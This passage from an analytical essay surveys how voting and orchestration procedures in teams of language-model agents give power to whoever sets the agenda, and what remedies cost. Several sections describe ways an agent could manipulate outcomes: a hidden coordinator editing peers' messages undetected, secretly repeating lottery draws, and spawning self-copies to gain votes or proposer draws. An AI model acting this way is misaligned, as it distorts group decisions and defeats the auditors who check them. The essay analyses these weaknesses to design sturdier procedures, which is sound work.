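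Every agent had the same right to make proposals, but some won much more often than others. In groups of ten different models, 90 of the 120 rounds produced a winner. Equal success would have meant nine wins each, but DeepSeek-R1 won 21 and Llama 2 won 16, while Gemma 3 and Llama 3 won one each. These are old models, so their ranking matters little now, but the differences were far too large to be due to chance. An equal right to make proposals therefore doesn't give agents equal influence when some write more persuasive proposals.

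Hota and Jokinen also report that the first proposer's law won 12% of the time in the mixed groups and 25% in groups of five copies of one model. They infer that diversity weakens the advantage of going first. But if every round had a winner, an agent with no advantage would win about 10% of the time in a group of ten and 20% in a group of five, so group size alone could explain most of the difference.

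The scoring rule probably affected the results too. A winning proposal earned 10 points, while a tie earned the agents 5 points each. If all five agents in a group voted for their own proposals, they would tie and earn 25 points in total, more than any decision could bring. Llama 2 agents voted for their own proposals 87% of the time when grouped with copies of themselves. That might reflect a preference for their own ideas or a sensible response to the scoring.

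### Coordinators that choose, edit and summarise

Many teams of agents have a coordinator with more control over the procedure than any of the agents above. *InconLens* (2026) describes systems with a central orchestrator as among the most widely used designs. In *ODSA* (2026), the orchestrator asks fresh copies of the model for solutions instead of solving the problem itself. It chooses which solutions to compare and decides when to stop and accept one, so it controls both the agenda and the commit rule. Only the orchestrator remembers the whole process, so the copies can't tell if two promising solutions were never compared.

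An orchestrator can also learn how to combine the agents' results. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* treats this as another decision developers can train, for example by rewarding the orchestrator when the team succeeds. Both methods it reviews combine results through a language model's summary, which it calls "lossy and uncalibrated". Unlike a vote, a summary leaves no count to check, so if it favours a different plan from the one most agents preferred, only someone who reads the original messages can tell.

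The agents may not know that they have a coordinator. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) compared groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents that had a visible leader, a hidden coordinator or no hierarchy. At set turns, the hidden coordinator edited the group's messages and sent them back to the other agents as updates to team policy. A search of those agents' messages found no sign that they had detected the coordinator.

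In a discussion of ethical dilemmas, groups with a hidden coordinator scored about one standard deviation higher than groups with a visible leader on what Fukui calls dissociation. The score combines how much the agents wrote in private with counts of certain keywords, so it is weak evidence of any kind of mental state. It also can't show whether the coordinator steered the group, because the coordinator had no preferred outcome. In a separate code review, every group in all three set-ups found at least one of the three planted errors, which left little room for the set-ups to differ on that measure.

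The comparison also changes more than visibility, because the visible leader was instructed to make final decisions and the hidden coordinator to organise the discussion. Still, among groups with extra ethical instructions, visible leaders said more in public than their team members, while hidden coordinators said less than theirs, so the agent that talks most in a log may not be the one that controls what the others read.

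A direct test would give the coordinator a favourite among options that form a cycle and compare how often the group chose that option when the coordinator was visible, hidden or unable to edit messages.

### When a model drafts the options

A language model can also write the options itself, so people can give their opinions in their own words instead of choosing from an organiser's list. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2026) accept that this can weaken the agenda setter, but argue that it may also give the model "a new form of agenda control". One of their examples is the Habermas Machine, in which a language model drafts statements from people's opinions and a voting procedure selects among them. Even a fair vote is limited to the statements the model has written.

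Their own toy example makes it easy to see how much this could matter. One agent favours solar power and the other nuclear power. Each has a language model that represents its opinion, and a statement's score for an agent is the probability that this model would write it:

| Statement | Solar agent | Nuclear agent | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 56% | 63% | 56% |
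| Go nuclear | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Invest in clean energy, prioritising solar | 49% | 14% | 14% |
| Wait and see | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A rule that protects the less satisfied agent picks the diverse portfolio statement. If the drafting model had not written that statement, the same rule would have picked "go nuclear", and the solar agent's score would have fallen from 56% to 20%. Anyone reading the record would still see a fair rule applied correctly to every statement on the list.

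Blair and Larson propose making fairness part of how a statement is written. Their method builds a statement one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and uses the agents' models to score possible continuations. To produce a single statement, it searches for the one with the best score for the least satisfied agent. In their experiments, the least satisfied agent did better with this search than with the Habermas Machine.

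Another method is a lottery over statements that maximises the product of the agents' expected scores. Provably, no group of agents could use its proportional share of the probability to get a lottery that some of its members like more and none like less.

This reduces the drafting model's power but does not eliminate it. There are too many possible statements to score them all, so in practice a base model can supply a shortlist of likely next tokens, and the method considers only those. If the base model always leaves out the words that a compromise needs, the agents' models cannot score that compromise.

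## Which procedures limit the agenda setter, and what do they cost?

A drafting model can sometimes change the winner by leaving a compromise off the list, and no voting procedure fully prevents this. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and a procedure picks A. If somebody withdraws B, C beats A, so removing a losing option has changed the winner. The same problem arises if the procedure picks B or C. So any procedure that chooses a single winner, and follows the majority when there are two options, gives some power to whoever controls the list.

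Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem, which also limits the blockchain fallback, shows that giving up majority rule doesn't solve the problem. With three or more options, a rule that always produces a consistent group ranking and respects unanimous preferences must either let one agent always get its way or let the group's ranking of two options depend on how agents rank other options.

The proof uses the same rotated rankings that produce a cycle. A set of agents is decisive if the group always prefers one option to another when every agent in the set does. The whole group is decisive because the rule respects unanimous preferences. Suppose a decisive set is split in two, with the first part ranking the options A-B-C, the second part B-C-A, and everyone else C-A-B. Both parts prefer B to C, so the group does too. If the group also prefers A to C, it agrees with the first part against everyone else.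 If it doesn't, it must prefer B to A, which agrees with the second part against everyone else. If the group ranks each pair using only the agents' preferences over that pair, this result doesn't depend on where anyone ranks the third option, and a similar argument extends it to every other pair. A decisive set of several agents therefore always contains a smaller decisive set, and repeated splitting ends with a single agent whose preferences the group always follows.

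Every remedy involves a tradeoff. Formulas that combine complete rankings let other options affect how two options compare, so adding or removing an option can change the result. Lotteries leave the result to chance, and high quotas leave some pairs of options undecided. Deliberation helps only if it makes the agents' rankings more similar. Numerical ratings fall outside the theorem, but they require a common scale and agents can gain by exaggerating.

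### Collecting complete rankings at once

If every agent submits a full ranking and a fixed formula picks the winner, there is no order of votes to control. Suppose 11 agents rank three plans:

| Number of agents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | B | C |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 7 votes to 4, B beats C by 9 to 2, and C beats A by 6 to 5. If the agents vote sincerely under the amendment procedure, a setter could get any of the three adopted.

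*Ranked pairs*, a method that Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, goes through the pairwise results from the largest majority to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would create a cycle with those already accepted. Here it accepts B over C, then A over B, and rejects C over A, so A wins. The Borda count gives B 13 points, A 12 and C 8, so B wins.

Someone must still choose the formula, and that choice can matter even without a cycle. The 2024 Concordia Contest tested how well language-model agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports several rankings of the same 26 agents. One agent, taehun_cgcal, came fourth on Elo, a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. It came joint second on Copeland's count of head-to-head wins, but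 eighth on ranked pairs. It then won the final, which was between the five submissions with the highest Elo ratings and a baseline agent. If the organisers had picked the top five by ranked pairs, taehun_cgcal would have missed the final.

None of the three methods predicted the final well. The agent in2ai_megamind came first or joint first on all of them but finished last in the final. Some of the differences may be noise, since many agents were close together.

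Borda is also easy to exploit by adding options. Suppose an agent that favours A submits a slightly worse copy of it, and all 11 agents rank the copy just below the original. With four options, a first place is worth three points. A now gets 23 points, B 17, C 14 and the copy 12, so A overtakes B. Adding the copy gives A an extra point from every agent, but gives B one only from the four agents that prefer B to A.

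The copy makes no difference under ranked pairs, because the copy has the same results as A against B and C. But the winner can still depend on whether the setter includes options that aren't copies. If the setter withholds B, C beats A and wins.

Another weakness of ranked pairs is that two teams that choose the same plan separately may choose a different one when their votes are pooled. An orchestrator could exploit this by deciding who votes together. Suppose a second team has 16 agents, of which six rank the plans A-C-B, five C-B-A and five B-A-C. Ranked pairs picks A for this team, as it did for the first. But if the orchestrator pools the two teams, B beats both A and C by 14 votes to 13 and wins.

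Borda can't produce this reversal, because a plan with the most points in each team also has the most in total. Brandl and Brandt (2026) prove in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that, under mild technical conditions, no non-random rule can both ignore copies and always keep a choice that two separate groups share.

### Letting chance decide

A *maximal lottery* gives each option a probability, chosen so that no rival option has a positive average margin against the option drawn. To get this average, the rival's margins against each option are weighted by the lottery's probabilities, with losses counted as negative. Such a lottery always exists, and if there is a Condorcet winner, that option gets a probability of 100%.

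In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Among the 11 agents, B beats C by seven votes, C beats A by one, and A beats B by three:

| Plan | Margin between the other two | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7/11 (64%) |
| B | 1 | 1/11 (9%) |
| C | 3 | 3/11 (27%) |

As a rival, B loses to A by three and beats C by seven, so its average margin is 7/11 × (−3) + 3/11 × 7 = 0. The averages for A and C are also zero. If all the margins are equal, as they are for the accuracy, speed and brevity agents, each option gets one third.

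When the inferior copy of A is added, it gets no probability and the other plans keep theirs. If some agents preferred the copy and others the original, the two could share A's 64%, but the probabilities of B and C wouldn't fall. Brandl and Brandt prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule of this kind with two properties. First, copies divide the original's probability just as they would if they were the only options. Second, if two groups would choose the same lottery separately, they can also choose it together.

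The second property offers limited protection because separate groups often choose different lotteries. The second team's lottery gives A and B 37.5% each and C 25%. Pooling the two teams still makes B certain to win.

A random draw makes decisions less predictable, since the same agents with the same rankings could get A today and C tomorrow. After every draw, some majority would rather switch, so the commit rule has to make the draw final. If an orchestrator can secretly repeat the draw, it has a 61% chance of getting B at least once in ten tries, although B should win only 9% of the time. A team can prevent this by agreeing in advance to use one public random number that nobody can predict or change.

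A lottery can also change abruptly when the mix of voters changes slightly. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three language models. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others, while Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle in which model 1 beats model 2, model 2 beats model 3, and model 3 beats model 1. All the margins are the same size. If 49% of the voters speak English, the lottery gives models 1 and 3 almost 50% each. At 51%, model 1 becomes the Condorcet winner and the lottery gives it 100%. Anyone who decides how many voters to recruit from each group can therefore influence the result.

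Khalaf and colleagues propose choosing the lottery that does best under the least favourable mix of voters. They tested this on data from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers. The ordinary maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while their version spread its probability over four models. Their version did better for the language groups that the ordinary lottery served worst, and slightly worse for those it served best. It also lost the guarantee about groups that choose the same lottery. Somebody still has to decide which groups count.

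### Rating agents with equilibria

The same mathematics can be used to rate AI systems. A maximal lottery is an equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each choose an option, and the player whose option the majority prefers wins an amount set by the majority margin. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes using such lotteries to align language models. A model trained this way could vary its answers when people's preferences form a cycle, which a single score can't represent.

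*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to leaderboards where anyone can submit any prompt as often as they like. A developer could raise its model's score by submitting many similar prompts that the model handles well. Marris and colleagues treat the ranking as a game in which two players each choose a model and a third chooses the prompt. They find an especially stable equilibrium of this game and rate each model by how much a player would lose by switching to it. Repeating a prompt or copying a model leaves every rating unchanged. Earlier ratings with this property worked only for games between two players with directly opposed interests.

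A rating that ignores duplicate voters would help when the voters are metrics. Two nearly identical accuracy metrics can outvote a speed metric, but under such a rating an exact copy adds nothing. This is a serious drawback when agents represent people, because ten users who want the same thing would count no more than one.

Ma and colleagues, who criticised leaderboards for hiding cycles, calculate a separate equilibrium for each context, such as a type of prompt or group of users. Every agent with a positive probability in that equilibrium is a winner in that context. A penalty term guarantees a single equilibrium and prevents the sudden jumps that Khalaf and colleagues found. Developers can also include the cost of running each agent in this term, so whoever sets it can make expensive agents less likely to win.

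### Choosing the proposer at random

A group could instead draw a member at random to make each proposal. This prevents one agent from holding the power permanently, but the agent drawn still gains from it. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) models members dividing a fixed sum by majority vote. If a proposal fails, another random draw picks the next proposer.

Suppose there are n members, where n is odd, and a dollar in the next round is worth δ dollars now. Before each draw, everyone has the same prospects, so a member who waits can expect a share worth δ/n. The proposer offers exactly that to (n − 1)/2 others, just enough for a majority, and keeps the rest:

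1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n)

Although the members are equal before the proposer is drawn, the resulting split is very unequal. With five members and no loss from waiting (δ = 1), the proposer keeps 60%, two others get 20% each, and two get nothing. In larger groups, the proposer's share falls towards half but grows as a multiple of an equal share. With δ = 1, that multiple is (n + 1)/2 for n members, or three in a group of five.

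Squintani notes in *Models of Elections* that the proposer gains less if others can amend the proposal before the vote. In a laboratory test, Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) found that amendments led to more equal divisions but longer delays, and that the proposer still got more than its partners. *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining* (Frechette, Kagel and Morelli, 2003) found that proposers had much less power than the theory predicts, because partners refused the small shares that the theory expects them to accept. AI agents told to maximise their own payoff might accept those shares.

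Random proposers work much better when preferences are single-peaked. *Voting with Random Proposers* (Gersbach and Valkanova, 2024) analyses a procedure in which each round puts a random member's proposal against the previous winner. It proves that the group reaches the Condorcet winner within a few rounds. Two rounds are enough if the preferences are sufficiently symmetric, or if either the default or the first proposer is not extreme. Strategic voting doesn't change the winner of any round.

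A cycle has no Condorcet winner. Suppose the accuracy, speed and brevity agents already use GPT-4, and in each round a randomly drawn agent proposes its own favourite. If everyone votes sincerely, GPT-4 has a two-in-three chance of remaining in use after the first round, because only the brevity agent's favourite can beat it. After six rounds, each model's chance of being in use is within three percentage points of one third. The random draws reduce the setter's control and, given enough rounds, the default's advantage, but they make the outcome close to a lottery.

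### Propose or Vote

*Propose or Vote* (Gersbach, 2025) describes a procedure in which members who make a proposal give up their vote. If only one member proposes, that proposal takes effect without a vote. If several do, a random draw selects two of their proposals, and the members who kept their votes choose between them. If nobody proposes, the group adopts the favourite option of a randomly chosen member.

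Gersbach studies options on a line, where each member prefers options closer to its favourite. If the number of members is odd, there is an equilibrium in which only the median member proposes and the group adopts the Condorcet winner. Any other member who proposed would lose its vote without bringing the result closer to its favourite.

Groups with an even number of members can do worse. Suppose four agents have favourites at −4, −3, 3 and 4. The two outer agents may propose their own favourites, and the two inner agents then split their votes, so a coin flip picks −4 or 4. The agent at −4 won't withdraw its proposal, because the group would then adopt 4. It won't moderate the proposal either, because it would have to propose something above 2 to win over the agent at 3, and it prefers the coin flip to that. Gersbach proposes adding an artificial voter whenever the number of members is even,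 and putting all the proposals through a series of two-way votes in random order. The median proposal is then the only equilibrium.

These results don't cover cycles, and the procedure can become unstable when there is one. Suppose the accuracy agent alone proposes, which would get GPT-4 adopted. The speed agent ranks GPT-4 last, so it proposes GPT-3.5. The brevity agent is now the only voter, and it picks GPT-3.5. That is the accuracy agent's last choice, so it would do better to stop proposing and let the speed agent propose Qwen1.5 alone. But Qwen1.5 is the brevity agent's last choice, so that agent has a reason to propose GPT-4. No division of roles is stable unless agents choose their roles at random.

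### Raising the quota or changing minds

A higher quota prevents some cycles, but it also makes the default harder to replace. With 11 agents, ruling out every possible cycle of three plans requires a quota of eight, so any four agents can block a change. Most of the power that came from ordering the votes then passes to whoever chooses the default.

Deliberation might remove cycles without a higher quota, by bringing the agents closer to ranking the options along a single line. In 2013, Christian List and three colleagues reported evidence of this shift among people in deliberative polls, where a sample of citizens answers questions, discusses an issue with briefing materials and experts, and answers again. For each poll, they found the largest share of participants whose rankings fit a single line. Discussion tended to raise this share, especially on issues with less public attention and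 among participants who seemed to deliberate more effectively.

Whoever frames the discussion can still influence which line the group settles on. Among the 11 agents, nine already fit a line with B in the middle, but discussion could make any of the three plans the middle one:

| Plan in the middle | Agents that change their minds | Their new ranking | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The four that ranked B-C-A | B-A-C | A |
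| B | The two that ranked C-A-B | C-B-A | B |
| C | The five that ranked A-B-C | A-C-B | C |

In each case the cycle disappears and the middle plan wins. A chair could therefore choose the winner by presenting its preferred plan as the natural compromise, and the final vote would look like a clear majority decision.

List's evidence comes from people who had balanced materials and trained moderators. The experiments on speaking order show that discussion can change what AI agents say they prefer, but not whether it brings their rankings closer to one line. If discussion does this only because agents copy the first speaker, the group avoids the cycle but loses information.

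### Can approval voting resist the order of presentation?

Approval voting needs no sequence of votes, but agents still see the options in some order. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026), in *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, model voters who approve an option only if it is acceptable and better than every option they have already seen.

Suppose five voters find both A and B acceptable, but two of them prefer A and three prefer B. If everyone sees their favourite first, they approve only that option, and B wins by three approvals to two. If everyone sees A first, the two who prefer A approve only A and the other three approve both, so A wins by five to three, although nobody's preferences have changed.

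Fioravanti and Terzopoulou prove that every approval-based rule whose result depends on the ballots can give a different result when the presentation order changes. In some cases, ordinary approval voting gives the same result in any order, such as when more voters rank one option first than find any other option acceptable.

Hiding information from the organiser limits it more than changing the rule does. Under approval voting and many similar rules, if the organiser knows nothing about the voters' preferences, no order is guaranteed to serve it at least as well as every other. But limited information, such as how many voters find each option acceptable, can restore the organiser's power. An orchestrator that has already questioned the agents usually knows more than that.

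Drawing a separate random order for each agent removes the organiser's control on average, though a particular draw can still favour one option. With AI agents, developers can also show the same options to fresh copies of an agent in several orders and combine the answers. It is not yet known whether AI agents follow Fioravanti and Terzopoulou's model, but the position bias in AI judges suggests that order matters.

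### Extra voters and extra options

Ignoring copied options doesn't protect a group from copied voters. Adding two agents that rank the plans B-C-A to the original 11 changes the ranked pairs winner from A to B. Adding two that rank them A-B-C instead changes the Borda winner from B to A. The lottery responds more gradually, and two extra B-C-A agents raise B's chance from 9% to 23%. Four extra B-C-A agents would make B the Condorcet winner, and B would then win under all three rules.

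Copies also help an agent under the other procedures. If one of five agents creates two copies of itself, the chance that a random draw picks it or a copy rises from 20% to 43%. Propose or Vote works by making a proposer give up its vote, but an agent could make a proposal and have its copies vote for it.

| Remedy | What it removes | Who still has power | What agents could exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
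| Ranked pairs | Control over voting order, gains from copied options | Whoever picks the options and the voters | Adding voters or a well-chosen new option |
| Borda | Control over voting order | Whoever picks the options and the voters | Adding weak copies of a favourite, ranking a strong rival last |
| Maximal lottery | Control over voting order, gains from copied options | Whoever runs the draw or sets the mix of voters | Repeating the draw, adding voters |
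| Random proposer | A permanent proposer | The agent drawn, and whoever runs the draw | Adding agents to the draw |
| Propose or Vote | A proposer's vote for its own proposal | Whoever runs the draw among several proposals | Voting through copies |
| Supermajority | Some cycles | Whoever sets the default | Forming a small group to block changes |
| Deliberation | Some cycles | Whoever frames the discussion | Stubbornness, long messages |
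| Random presentation order | The organiser's choice of order | Whoever picks the options | Submitting several versions so that one is likely to appear early |

A team can limit extra voters by giving each user or each role one vote, however many agents work for it, and by fixing the list of voters before anyone sees the options. Closing the list of options early would stop an agent from adding an option after seeing the rankings, but it would also exclude any compromise the agents discover during discussion.
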